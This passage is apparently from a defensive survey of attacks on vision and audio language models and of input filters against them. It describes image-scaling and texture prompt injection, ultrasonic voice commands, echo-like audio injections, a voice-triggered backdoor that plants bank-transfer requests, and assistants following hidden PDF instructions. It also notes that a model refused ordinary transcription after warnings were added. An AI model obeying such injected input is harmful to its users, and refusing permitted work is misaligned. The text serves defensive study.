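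Another option is to detect the hidden content by shrinking an image, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original, since a large difference suggests an attack. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) tested two detectors that compared the overall distribution or position of light and dark pixels. Both missed small hidden marks, which barely affect the whole image. For larger changes, Quiring and Rieck made the detectors unreliable by matching the hidden image's range of brightness to that of the visible one.

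Other defences repair the pixels that the resizing software would read. *Decamouflage* (2020) notes that these repairs can lower image quality, and proposes another detector instead.

### Hidden words that survive averaging

Averaging removes patterns made of isolated pixels but keeps broad areas of light and dark. In November 2026, Zhao, Ji and colleagues exploited this in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They used an image generator to blend instructions into textured scenes such as foliage and woven cloth. At 512 by 512 pixels, the texture tends to mask the words. When the image shrinks, the texture fades and the words can stand out.

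Researchers showed 300 images with hidden instructions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash, and asked each model to describe the image and any text in it. An attack counted as successful if the model reported the hidden instruction in the shrunken version but not in the original.

| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
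| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The attack is therefore mainly a danger when software shrinks images drastically. Even Gemma 4's smallest budget, 70 vectors, allows an image of about 400 by 400 pixels. However, the test images were only 512 pixels wide, so shrinking them to 64 pixels was an eightfold reduction. A large photograph can shrink eightfold and still be 400 pixels wide, and the study didn't test whether hidden words would emerge in that case.

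A model can also notice a hidden instruction without acting on it. Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages and had two AI agents use the pages. Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.7% of cases, compared with 37.3% in the baseline condition, but took an action that served the attacker in only 4.0%, compared with 2.3% in the baseline. For GPT-4o, the rate of such actions rose from 1.7% to 3.7%. Gemini's increase amounts to about five extra actions in 300 cases.

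Ordinary transformations made almost no difference against these images. In a separate test on the open model Qwen2.5-VL, the attack succeeded in 68% of cases without a defence and in 67% to 69% after averaging, blurring, JPEG compression or random masking. An operator who turned on averaging to stop the sloth-and-shark attack would still be exposed to this one.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with ScaleGuard, a detector that compares the original with nine smaller versions and rejects the image if text consistently appears only in the small ones. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. They then gave the attacker access to the detector and one round of retraining. The new images succeeded in 42.5% of cases without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it, so the detector stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked. One round is a mild test because a persistent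 attacker could run many more.

ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the first test and none of the 40 in the second. Even with no errors on 70 images, the true rate of wrongly rejected images could be around 4%. The detector also examines ten versions of every image, and the study doesn't report how much delay this adds.

### Details that never reach the model

Shrinking can also hide something from the model that a person can plainly see. In *Certified Interface Aliases* (September 2026), Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues created pairs of images that look different at full size but become identical, bit for bit, when a model's own software shrinks them. In one pair, one image shows three marks and the other shows two. A model asked to count the marks has to give the same answer for both images, or the same probability of each answer, so its average accuracy on the pair is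 exactly 50%. Asking it to look again or reason for longer can't improve that accuracy.

The method uses patterns that K maps to zero. In the earlier row of four pixels, swapping 100 and 120 changed the large image but not the small one. Real resizing software uses whole-number weights, so Cakiroglu and colleagues could search for whole-number patterns that cancel exactly and are visible to a person. They built 45 pairs of visibly different images that become identical when shrunk, for three models. Averaging doesn't prevent this, and at some sizes it makes exact cancellation simple, as the four-pixel example shows.

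Such images could defeat a system that checks uploads. Lohn had already noted that a scaling attack could show people forbidden content while an automated censor receives a harmless image. An exact match makes this problem worse, because improving the model would not help unless it also received a different view of the image.

The risk is limited in practice. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 20 resizing setups. The construction was possible in the 17 that shrank images by a whole-number factor, such as two, but not in the three that used other ratios. Ordinary images are seldom a suitable size, though an attacker can choose the size. When the researchers resized 200 ordinary benchmark images to fit, only 48 produced a matching pair, and the added marks were clearly legible in only eight. Random resizing could move an image away from a whole-number ratio, so it is more useful here than against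 optimised noise.

Honest users lose detail far more often, usually starting with small print. A scanned A4 page at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels, and a small letter in 8-point type is about 17 pixels high. Gemma 4's largest budget, 1,120 vectors, shrinks the letter to about 9 pixels. With 280 vectors it is 4.5 pixels high, and with 70 it is just over 2, which is too few to distinguish an "e" from a "c". Heavy compression and 3-bit colour can also erase thin strokes and faint print.

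An attacker who writes a request in an image can use bigger letters, so shrinking images enough to make the request unreadable would first destroy most of the text that users need.

Some systems avoid part of this loss by sending the model enlarged sections of an image as well as the whole, but it is hard to know which section matters. In Cakiroglu and colleagues' tests on 1,280 benchmark items, giving a model a higher-resolution crop made it 2.1 percentage points less accurate at checking steps of reasoning about an image. Picking the best of ten crops would have made it 3.5 points more accurate, but the researchers needed the correct answers to know which crop was best.

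## Filtering and re-encoding audio

An operator whose model must accept audio can filter or re-encode each recording before the model receives it. This works well against signals outside the frequencies of human speech, but attacks within those frequencies are much harder to remove. Most filters that stopped ready-made attacks failed against attackers who planned for them.

### What each change removes

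A recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, the number of measurements it holds per second. At 16,000 measurements a second (16 kHz), the highest frequency it can represent is 8 kHz. To reduce the sampling rate to 8 kHz, software applies a low-pass filter, which removes frequencies above 4 kHz, and then keeps every second measurement. Most speech remains intelligible, since traditional telephone lines carried an even narrower range, but "s" and "f" become harder to tell apart. The filter removes an attacker's signal at 6 kHz but not one at 2 kHz.

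The filter has to be applied before the audio is resampled to 8,000 measurements a second. Otherwise, a 5 kHz tone would turn into a 3 kHz tone, because the two produce the same numbers at that rate. Resampling without the filter can therefore move a signal into the range of speech, much as carelessly shrinking an image can make a hidden picture visible.

Quantisation rounds each measurement to fewer levels, as reducing colour depth does for pixels. Cutting 16 bits to 6 leaves levels about 1,024 of the original steps apart, so a change of 100 steps usually disappears. Adding random noise can drown out a faint pattern that depends on exact measurements, without removing anything. Engineers give the noise's strength in decibels (dB), and noise 30 dB below the speech has a thousandth of the speech's power.

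A codec compresses sound by keeping only what a listener needs. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) describes earlier proposals to use MP3 compression against attacks, since it discards sounds too faint for people to hear. Speech codecs can discard far more. Linear predictive coding treats each measurement x(n) as a weighted sum of the p measurements before it, plus a remainder e(n):

x(n) = Σₖ aₖ x(n − k) + e(n), for k from 1 to p

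The weights aₖ describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract, and e(n) represents the sound from the vocal cords. A system can store 20 weights for each short stretch of speech, replace e(n) with random noise, and rebuild a recognisable sentence. An attack can still work after this process only if it changes the weights, which means changing the speech sounds themselves.

### Ultrasonic commands

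Limiting the frequency band works best against commands that people can't hear. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) shifted spoken commands above 20 kHz and played them to 16 models of phone, computer, smart speaker and car, running seven speech recognition systems. The commands worked on nearly all of them. They made Siri start a video call, switched a phone to airplane mode and changed the route in an Audi's navigation system.

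The attack works because a microphone slightly distorts what it receives. If s is the incoming sound, the microphone's output is roughly

A·s + B·s²

where B is small. The attacker sends s = (1 + m) cos(2πft), where m is the voice command and f is an ultrasonic frequency called the carrier. Squaring s gives (1 + m)²/2 plus terms at about twice the carrier frequency. Since (1 + m)²/2 = 1/2 + m + m²/2, the output contains the command m at its ordinary speaking frequencies. The device's low-pass filter then removes the ultrasound and leaves the command.

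To block ultrasonic commands, a band limit has to act before or inside the microphone, because by the time a recording reaches the operator's software, the command is already in the speech band and resampling can't separate it from a real voice. Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound. They note that the iPhone 6 Plus, the only device that did not carry out their spoken commands, resisted the attack well. For existing microphones, they propose a circuit that detects the ultrasonic signal before the low-pass filter and subtracts the command it carries.

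They also trained a small software classifier to spot the traces that the distortion leaves between 500 and 1,000 Hz. It correctly labelled all 14 test recordings, seven of which were genuine. With so few genuine recordings, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as a third.

The original attack had a range of only 2 cm to 1.75 m, depending on the device. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports success in every attempt on an Android phone at 3 m and in 80% of attempts on an Amazon Echo at 2 m. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), an array of ultrasonic speakers later extended the range to 7.6 m.

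A recording that arrives as a file is easier to protect. It doesn't pass through the operator's microphone, so correct resampling to 16 kHz removes any ultrasound in it.

### Attacks inside the speech band

Most computed attacks on audio models use the same frequencies as speech. Filtering out all of those frequencies would remove the words too, so defenders have looked for changes to the audio that damage an attack more than they damage the speech.

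*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara et al., 2021) detects attacks on speech recognisers by transcribing each recording before and after a transformation such as filtering or re-encoding. The system flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much, because the transformation often disrupts an attack but should barely change the transcript of genuine speech.

WaveGuard was right 83% to 100% of the time against four existing attacks that had not been designed with it in mind. The researchers then tested it against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked and optimised each recording to produce the same false transcript before and after the transformation. In the table, guessing would achieve 50%, and the first column of results covers the attack that the researchers adapted to create the informed one.

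| Transformation | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Accuracy, attacker informed | Loudness of the attack that defeated it, relative to the speech | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 6 bits | 98.5% | 50% | −37 dB | 0.001 s |
| Filtering of high and low frequencies | 99.5% | 50% | −44 dB | 0.035 s |
| Resampling | 100% | 50% | −33 dB | 0.148 s |
| Rebuilding from a spectrogram | 100% | 95.5%, or 50% if louder | −15 dB | 0.569 s |
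| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 86%, or 50% if louder | −17 dB | 0.781 s |

Without a defence, the attack needed a loudness of only −45 dB. For comparison, background noise in a quiet room is about 31 dB below a person talking. The three simpler transformations therefore failed against attacks quieter than room noise, while the two that rebuild speech from a compact description forced the attacker to add a clearly audible sound.

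An audible attack is still useful if nobody who hears it would object. A pupil trying to get the quiz answer doesn't mind how the recording sounds, and when an agent collects audio from the web, there may be no person listening.

The results may also overstate how well these methods would protect a language model. Hussain and colleagues explain that the attacker had to control every word of a transcript, before and after the transformation. An attacker trying to jailbreak a language model may need to control only the first few words of its reply.

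### Added noise and ALMGuard

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) tested noise as a defence for models that answer spoken questions. They attacked four models of their own with faint perturbations computed from the models' weights, and 90% to 94% of the jailbreaks succeeded. Adding random noise 60 dB below the speech cut the success rate to between 3% and 8%. Louder noise, at 24 dB below the speech, cut it to 2.5% or less.

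The attacker in those tests didn't know about the noise. When the researchers designed attacks to account for it, 68% succeeded on one model despite the louder noise, compared with 91% on the same model with no defence. These attacks needed a much louder perturbation, with about 100,000 times the energy relative to the speech. Each attack stopped after 100 rounds of optimisation, and Peri and colleagues expect more rounds would raise the success rate.

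*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds a computed pattern to the audio instead of random noise. It optimises one fixed change to the spectrogram so that a model refuses known jailbreaks, much as UniGuard does with images. To protect ordinary speech, it scores each frequency band by its effect on refusals divided by its effect on speech recognition, and alters only the 48 highest-scoring bands of 128. On Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, changing every band raised the share of misrecognised words from 7% to 27%, while changing only those 48 raised it to 9%.

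The ALMGuard paper compared its defense with three simple filters and two written warnings on four open models. The table averages the results separately for three attacks that alter the sound and three that rely on wording or added context. The last column gives the share of words that Qwen2-Audio got wrong in harmless recordings.

| Defence | Attacks through sound | Attacks through wording | Words misrecognised |
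|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% | 6.9% |
| Added noise | 18% | 33% | 12.1% |
| Smoothing | 25% | 32% | 8.7% |
| Resampling | 25% | 32% | 7.9% |
| Written reminder to be responsible | 26% | 24% | 33.1% |
| Written examples of refusals | 23% | 20% | 15.8% |
| ALMGuard | 5% | 24% | 8.7% |

The filters at least halved the success of attacks that work through sound but did almost nothing against attacks that work through wording. This is expected, since a persuasive request still gets through any filter that keeps speech intelligible. The written warnings helped against both kinds of attack but made Qwen2-Audio much worse at transcription. Jin and colleagues suspect that the warnings led it to refuse ordinary transcription tasks.

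These attackers also didn't know about the defences. The researchers then optimised one of the attacks against each defence on another model, LLaMA-Omni. More than 70% of attacks succeeded against every filter and warning. ALMGuard did best, but it lowered the success rate by only 11.9% from 78%. Optimising the attack against the smoothing filter even made it stronger than it had been with no defence, perhaps because an attack that survives smoothing is more robust in general.

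### Prompt injection hidden in an echo

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) showed that a third party can control a model through a recording that sounds normal. For example, an attacker might alter a podcast that a user then asks an assistant to summarise. The attacker can't know what the user will ask, so the researchers optimised each recording over many possible requests, as Bailey and colleagues had done with images, and tested it on new requests.

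Researchers attacked 13 open audio-language models, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio, GLM-4-Voice, Gemma 3n and Voxtral Mini. They tried to make the models claim that the recording was empty, refuse the user, state falsehoods, pass on a malicious link, adopt a persona or misuse software tools. Average success rates for these six goals ranged from 79% to 96%. On Gemma 3n, altering only 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording still worked in 58% of cases, and altering 30 seconds worked in 89%.

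Earlier attacks often added a faint hiss that careful listeners could notice and simple filters could sometimes remove. This attack alters the recording to resemble the natural echo of a room. An echo of a voice has the same frequencies as the voice, so no cut-off frequency can separate the two.

SpeechGPT was the only one of the 13 models to resist the attack well, which achieved each of the five goals tested on it in only 15% to 42% of cases. SpeechGPT converts sound into codes from a set of just 1,000, and Chen, Wang and colleagues think this left the attack too few options. Two other models with more than 16,300 codes offered little resistance. SpeechGPT's result fits Fort's argument that turning input into tokens limits an attacker, though SpeechGPT differs from the other models in other ways too.

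The attack needs a model's weights, but some commercial services run models whose weights are public. The researchers sent altered recordings to voice agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI. On the two agents closest to the attacked models, success rates for the six goals ranged from 52% to 98%. They ranged from 14% to 65% on a larger Mistral model that shares an audio encoder with the attacked one. These rates somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the researchers sent only recordings that had already worked on their own copies of the models.

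None of the simple defences worked well, even though the attacker hadn't planned for them. Adding a warning with examples to the prompt lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most goals. When the model checked its own replies for injected instructions, it caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies.

The researchers also adapted WaveGuard, using quantisation, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding. WaveGuard was built to compare transcripts, which a language model's replies are not, so they compared the probabilities the model gave to possible outputs before and after each change. Each version scored below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The scores measure only detection, so an operator can't tell from them how often a transformed recording would hijack the model.

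A detector that examined the model's attention, meaning how strongly each part of the input influences the reply, did much better, catching 93% of attacks. Of the recordings it flagged, 98% were real attacks. Once the attacker knew about the detector, it caught 69% of attacks, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 points.

*AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that also works inside the model, but against jailbreaks. The researchers found that a model's middle layers often contain a signal that a spoken request is risky, but the later layers fail to turn it into a refusal. Their defence detects this signal and activates extra safety components. Across six models and three sets of known attacks, it cut the average rate of unsafe replies from 17.9% to 0.4%, but slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. Unlike a filter, such methods require the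 operator to have access to the model's internals.

### When a filter makes refusals less reliable

Ordinary changes to a recording can affect whether a model refuses a request, even when the words stay the same. Feng and colleagues' attack exploited this with 20 signal changes. A defensive filter also changes the signal, so it may turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse.

Small changes to a recording can make a jailbreak much less reliable. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes attacks on Gemini Flash that the researchers found by trying many random alterations of a spoken request. Speeding up the original recording by 10% before applying the same alterations made the jailbreaks ten times less reliable.

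Small changes to audio can also make a model more likely to give harmful answers. Peri and colleagues took harmful questions that SpeechGPT had handled safely and added random noise, without any attack. For 20% to 22% of the questions, SpeechGPT gave a harmful answer to at least one of three noisy copies. The figure for their own models was at most 7%. In Jin and colleagues' tests, adding noise raised the success rate of one attack on Lyra-Base from 43% to 55%. All three filters tested raised the success rate of spoken persuasion against Qwen2.5-Omni from 78% to between 84% and 86%.

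A persistent attacker can also exploit random filters by resubmitting the same recording, since fresh noise gives each attempt a new chance of success, much as a new voice did in Feng and colleagues' tests. A fixed filter removes that chance, but an attacker can learn to plan for the filter. Operators who add noise should therefore also limit repeated requests and measure how often the model refuses plain harmful requests with the filter on.

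### What filtering costs users

Resampling was the least harmful filter in Jin and colleagues' tests, adding one misrecognised word per hundred on Qwen2-Audio, while noise added about five. Noise also lowered the quality of the model's answers about speech and other sounds from 6.3 to 5.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. Peri and colleagues found that noise reduced the rate at which three of their models gave helpful answers to harmless questions by 7 to 12 percentage points.

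Filtering may cause more recognition errors for people whom speech systems already misunderstand. A filter is more likely to make a word unrecognisable when the speaker has an unfamiliar accent or a quiet voice, or is in a noisy room. Jin and colleagues counted recognition errors on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, which are clearer than most phone calls.

Tone of voice depends largely on pitch, rhythm and loudness. Resampling to 8 kHz keeps most of this, though it dulls music and removes high-pitched sounds that might reveal a faulty machine. Linear predictive coding loses the pitch if it uses random noise in place of the sound of the vocal cords, so a question can sound like a statement. WaveGuard avoids these losses by using the altered copy only for detection and passing on the original, but the system then has to transcribe every recording twice.

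Delay matters most in live conversation. On the processor that Hussain and colleagues used, the two strongest transformations added 0.6 to 0.8 seconds per recording to the 2.5 seconds that the faster of their two recognisers took. Quantisation took a thousandth of a second but gave little protection against an informed attacker.

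## Converting images and speech to text before the model reads them

An operator can also use software to convert each image or recording to text and give the main model only the text. An ordinary text filter can then check everything the model receives. However, the conversion software becomes a new target for attackers, and it can leave out details that matter.

### What passes through a converter

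Systems use three main kinds of converter. A captioner is a vision-language model that describes an image in a few sentences. Optical character recognition (OCR) finds the writing in an image and outputs only that writing as text. A speech recogniser transcribes a recording.

All three are bottlenecks. By the earlier count, an image of 512 by 512 pixels holds about 6.3 million bits, while a caption of 100 tokens holds about 1,660. No pixels reach the main model, so an optimised pattern of pixels can steer it only by changing the words that the captioner writes.

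A readable request still gets through, but it reaches the model as text, the form in which models usually refuse requests most reliably. When the pupil in the earlier example photographs a request for the quiz answer, OCR converts the photo into the same text that the assistant refused when the pupil typed it.

Converting inputs to text does little against attacks that also work as text. Role-play was the strongest single-recording attack in Feng and colleagues' tests, and a transcript preserves its wording. Conversion can also strengthen a prompt injection, since models follow planted instructions more readily when the instructions arrive as text.

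### Converting everything or only suspicious inputs

If the operator converts every input to text, the main model never receives pixels or sound, but every user loses whatever the text leaves out. The operator can instead convert an input only when a check finds a warning sign. Most users then keep the full image, but the model receives each image at least once, and the defence fails whenever the check misses an attack.

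The best-known defence of the second kind is ECSO, which Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. It uses one vision-language model for all four steps:

1. The model answers the user's question with the image, as usual.
2. The model receives its own answer and judges whether it is harmful. If not, the user gets the answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model writes a caption of the image, guided by the user's question.
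4. The model answers the question again from the caption, without the image. The prompt also tells it to answer in a harmless and ethical way.

The guidance in step 3 preserves details that a general caption might omit. In one of the paper's examples, a question depends on where two elephants are standing. Only the guided caption gave their positions, and it led to the right answer, while the general caption led to a wrong one.

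ECSO saves little computing compared with converting every image to text. Captioning every image takes two model runs per request, one for the caption and one for the answer. ECSO also takes two, one for the answer and one for the check, plus two more when the check finds a problem. Its advantage is that ordinary users get answers based on the image itself.

### What ECSO achieved on early models

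ECSO grew out of an experiment with 1,110 harmful typed requests, each paired with a harmless photograph that the model didn't need. With the photograph attached, four of the five models tested gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without it, all five gave harmless answers almost every time.

That result is now mainly of historical interest. In 2026 tests by Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, attaching an unrelated photograph barely changed how often newer models complied with harmful requests.

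Gou and colleagues then tested ECSO on MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that puts most of the harmful content in the image. The table shows the share of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5, averaged over eight subjects such as fraud and malware.

| Form of the harmful content | Direct answer | With ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated picture | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Writing in an image | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| Computer-generated picture with writing | 48.8% | 86.4% |
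| Typed text only | 81.9% | not applicable |

The paper reports averages of 31.7% and 32.1% for direct answers to the two kinds of image with writing, but its own results for the eight subjects average 48.1% and 48.8%. The correct averages reduce ECSO's gain to about 42 and 38 percentage points, which is still large. The researchers also left out five of the benchmark's 13 subjects because even text-only models handled them poorly, so the averages cover the subjects where conversion had the best chance of helping.

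Some of ECSO's gain came from its instruction to be harmless. On malware, LLaVA gave harmless answers to 47.7% of typed requests but to between 84% and 98% of image requests with ECSO, which is better than conversion should achieve if it only restored the model's response to typed text. Gou and colleagues credit the instruction for results above the typed baseline.

On the 1,110 typed requests, ECSO raised LLaVA's rate of harmless answers from about 20% to 91.8%. In a further test that kept the image alongside the caption in the last step, the rate was still 85.6%, so most of the improvement on those requests didn't depend on removing the image. Removal can work by itself, as the first experiment showed, and it mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the image contains the harmful content. But the results don't separate the two effects well enough to show how much conversion alone would achieve.

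### What conversion costs in accuracy

ECSO barely changed the models' scores on ordinary image questions, mostly because it rarely converted an image to text. Across five models and three benchmarks, the self-check wrongly flagged 0% to 4.6% of harmless questions.

Accuracy may fall much more on the converted questions than on the benchmark as a whole. ShareGPT4V, one of the five models, flagged 4.24% of the questions on the MMBench benchmark. Its score fell from 66.5 to 66.1 with guided captions and to 65.8 with general ones. If the whole loss came from the flagged questions, accuracy on them fell by about 0.4 / 0.0424 ≈ 9 points with guided captions and 0.7 / 0.0424 ≈ 17 points with general ones. An operator who converted every image could see similar losses on all image questions, although the flagged questions may not be typical.

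Refusing every flagged question would be simpler than captioning the image and trying again, but it lowered LLaVA's MMBench score from 64.2 to 63.8. Captioning and retrying therefore recovered a little usefulness.

### Why newer models gain less

Jia and colleagues later tested ECSO on GPT-4o, using the same four attacks as in their tests of UniGuard and JailGuard.

| Attack on GPT-4o | No defence | ECSO | Share of successful attacks removed |
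|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction (CS-DJ) | 23.0% | 13.2% | 43% |
| Writing in an image (FigStep) | 9.7% | 8.3% | 14% |
| Coded request (MML) | 56.6% | 27.5% | 51% |
| Split request (HIMRD) | 12.9% | 5.7% | 56% |

ECSO beat nine of the 12 other defences on the coded request, probably because it checks the model's answer. A coded request may look harmless to a filter, but the model's decoded answer is openly harmful.

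The gains are smaller than on LLaVA partly because the attacks started with lower success rates. A 9.7% success rate can't fall by 40 points. The starting rates are low in part because Jia and colleagues use a strict rule for counting successes.

ECSO's reliance on a self-check probably also limits how much it helps a well-trained model. GPT-4o already refuses many requests that it recognises as harmful, so the attacks that succeed are disproportionately ones it fails to recognise. The model may repeat that mistake when it judges its own answer.

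Tests on newer open models support this explanation. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) used HADES, a set of harmful images with jailbreak text and unsafe instructions. The table shows the share of replies that another model classified as safe.

| Model | No defence | ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.4% | 35.2% |
| Molmo2 8B | 41.0% | 91.3% |
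| InternVL 3.5 8B | 62.6% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 92.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.2% | 92.2% |

ECSO made Molmo2 much safer but barely helped Gemma 3, which was less safe to begin with. D'Incà and colleagues suggest that this is because models differ in how well they identify their own unsafe answers. They also attribute it to ECSO leaving the image out of the self-check. This second explanation is doubtful, because Gou and colleagues include the image by default and found that judgements were about as accurate without it.

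An operator should therefore measure how often a model detects its own harmful answers before relying on ECSO. A separate checker might detect harmful answers that the main model misses, and an attacker would then have to get past both models.

### Attacks on the converter

A captioner is a vision-language model, so an optimised image can attack it. Bailey and colleagues made images that caused LLaVA to output a fixed sentence. If LLaVA were the captioner, that sentence could be an instruction to the main model. Converting the image to text still helps, because a filter can check the plain words of the caption. An image that makes the captioner call a cat a dog is harder to catch, because the false caption looks normal.

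Speech recognisers are vulnerable too. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on Whisper, a widely used family of recognisers from OpenAI. Whisper ends each transcript with a special marker. The researchers computed 0.64-second sounds that make Whisper produce this marker immediately, leaving the transcript empty. For each of eight versions of Whisper, a single sound played before the speech resulted in empty transcripts for between 97.8% and 99.7% of new recordings. Random noise of the same length had no effect.

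Forcing an empty transcript gives an attacker little control over an assistant that reads only transcripts, because the assistant receives no request. The attack is much more useful when the transcript goes to a filter while the original audio goes to an audio-language model or a human audience. The filter has nothing to block, so the harmful speech gets through. Raina and colleagues note this risk for systems that moderate speech. An operator can reduce it by rejecting any recording that contains sound but produces an empty transcript.

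A related attack changes the converter's task. Raina (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, found a short sound that made Whisper translate speech even though the operator had set it to transcribe. A filter that looks for words in the speaker's language could then miss them because they have been translated.

Attackers can also disrupt live speech recognition by adding noise, though it is hard to compute the noise in time because they can't hear words before the speaker says them. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict the next words from what the speaker had already said, and used the prediction to shape the noise. The noise had a hundredth of the power of the speech. It raised the recogniser's word error rate from about 2% to 35.6%, roughly three times the rate of the best earlier live attack.

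This attack corrupts a transcript but doesn't let the attacker choose the words in it, so it is better suited to evading a filter than to inserting an instruction. The researchers trained it directly against their main target, Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recogniser older than Whisper.

### A converter with a hidden instruction

An attacker who can tamper with the recogniser before the operator installs it doesn't need to alter the recordings. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trained recognisers to behave normally for most people but change the transcript when one particular person speaks. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a certain input activates. The trigger is the person's natural voice, and as little as two minutes of real recordings was enough to train the model to respond to it.

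In one test, the tampered recogniser inserted a request for a $5,000 bank transfer into 96.9% of the target's transcripts. The researchers passed these transcripts to AI agents built on GPT-4o and several Claude models, with access to a simulated bank. The agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

A text filter has trouble with this attack because a request for a bank transfer is not harmful in itself, and the agent receives it as part of the user's message. The transcript also contains no information about the voice that triggered it. Showing users the transcript before the agent acts would give them a chance to notice words they didn't say.

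Accuracy tests may give some warning of tampering. In a simpler version of the attack, which replaced the target's words with a fixed phrase, one Whisper model's error rate on new recordings rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. On recordings like those used in the tampering, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.2%, so an operator who tested only such recordings could miss the change. Further training on clean data removed the backdoor. Disguising speakers' voices also reduced its effect, but an attacker who planned for the disguise could get around it.

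### Text that people can't see

A PDF can contain text that doesn't appear on the page. Text extraction software copies this hidden text along with the visible text, so the model may receive an instruction that the user never saw.

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested this with an algebra quiz. Two versions of the PDF looked identical, each showing five problems and an optional challenge. The second also had a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0, in hidden text. Howard asked Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to prepare an answer sheet for each version, without mentioning the hidden text.

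Neither assistant added a sixth problem to the clean quiz. Given the altered quiz, both solved a sixth problem correctly (t = 3 or t = 8). Claude pointed out that the problem wasn't on the printed page but included it for completeness. Codex solved it despite stating that it treated hidden notes to AI systems as content, not instructions.

Both assistants followed the instruction that looked like part of the assignment but ignored more suspicious additions. They didn't follow a request for a cryptographic signature or repeat a phrase from *The Shining*, and neither visibly answered a question about which model it was. They kept the visible problems in their printed order, although the hidden text reversed two of them.

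The experiment had only one run for each assistant and version, so it can't show how often this happens. Howard also didn't control how the assistants processed the PDFs. The experiment does show a weakness in blocking images by passing on a document's text instead of pictures of its pages. An operator can avoid invisible text by turning each page into a picture and running OCR on it, since OCR reads only what the picture shows. This takes longer and introduces reading errors. The operator can instead compare the OCR result with the extracted text and flag any large difference.

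### Risks that are audible but not in the words

A perfect transcript can still omit the reason a request is dangerous. If a child asks how to use a power drill, a careful assistant should tell the child to find an adult, but an assistant that reads only the transcript can't tell that the speaker is a child.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, tested whether models that hear the audio do better. They wrote requests that were harmless for an adult in a quiet room, then changed the speaker's voice or the background sound. They reminded each audio-language model that such sounds might matter. For comparison, they gave text models the same requests with a written note, such as one saying the speaker is a child. The table shows how often the models recognised the risk and gave a warning or declined. The written-note column uses the safest of three text models.

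| Risk | Text with written note | Best audio model | GPT-4o's audio version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 92.5% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Speaker with slurred speech | 100% | 76.1% | 2.7% |
| Angry speaker asking about a dangerous tool | 88.8% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Child audible in the background | 99.5% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe sound that the user asks to amplify | 100% | 50.9% | 2.8% |

Access to the sound was therefore not enough. The leading models could usually identify the cue when asked about it directly, but often didn't act on it. One much better result came from Gemini 3 Pro, which warned the user or held back in 94.3% of cases when the user raised a sensitive subject with other people audible nearby.

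These results suggest adding notes about the sound to the transcript. *AudioGuard* describes a similar approach for a safety filter, in which one part checks the transcript, another detects cues such as a child's voice or gunfire, and a set of rules combines the two results. A note helps only if the detector is right. The written notes in the VoxSafeBench comparison were always correct, so a real system would score lower.

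Leaving out the voice can also make a system fairer. Wang and colleagues had two speakers who differed only in a cue such as gender, age or accent read the same account of their qualifications, then asked models which speaker was more competent. In English, Gemini 3 Pro stayed neutral only 4% of the time. A model given only the two identical transcripts could not base its answer on these cues.

### Whether transcripts make models safer

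Transcribing speech seems to make little difference to how often models refuse plain harmful requests. Wang and colleagues gave audio-language models the same requests as text and as clear speech, and most models refused both about equally often. Gemini 3 Pro refused more of the spoken requests in English than the typed ones (92.1% versus 82.5%). The researchers discarded recordings that Whisper transcribed poorly, so the typed requests are a reasonable stand-in for good transcripts.

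Some models showed the opposite pattern with private information. When users asked for help with text containing account numbers or passwords, Gemini 3 Pro repeated the secret in 23.9% of typed cases and 77.7% of spoken ones. Transcribing the speech first would probably have prevented many of these leaks. The open models repeated secrets 3 to 7 percentage points less often in speech than in text, so transcription would not reduce their leaks.

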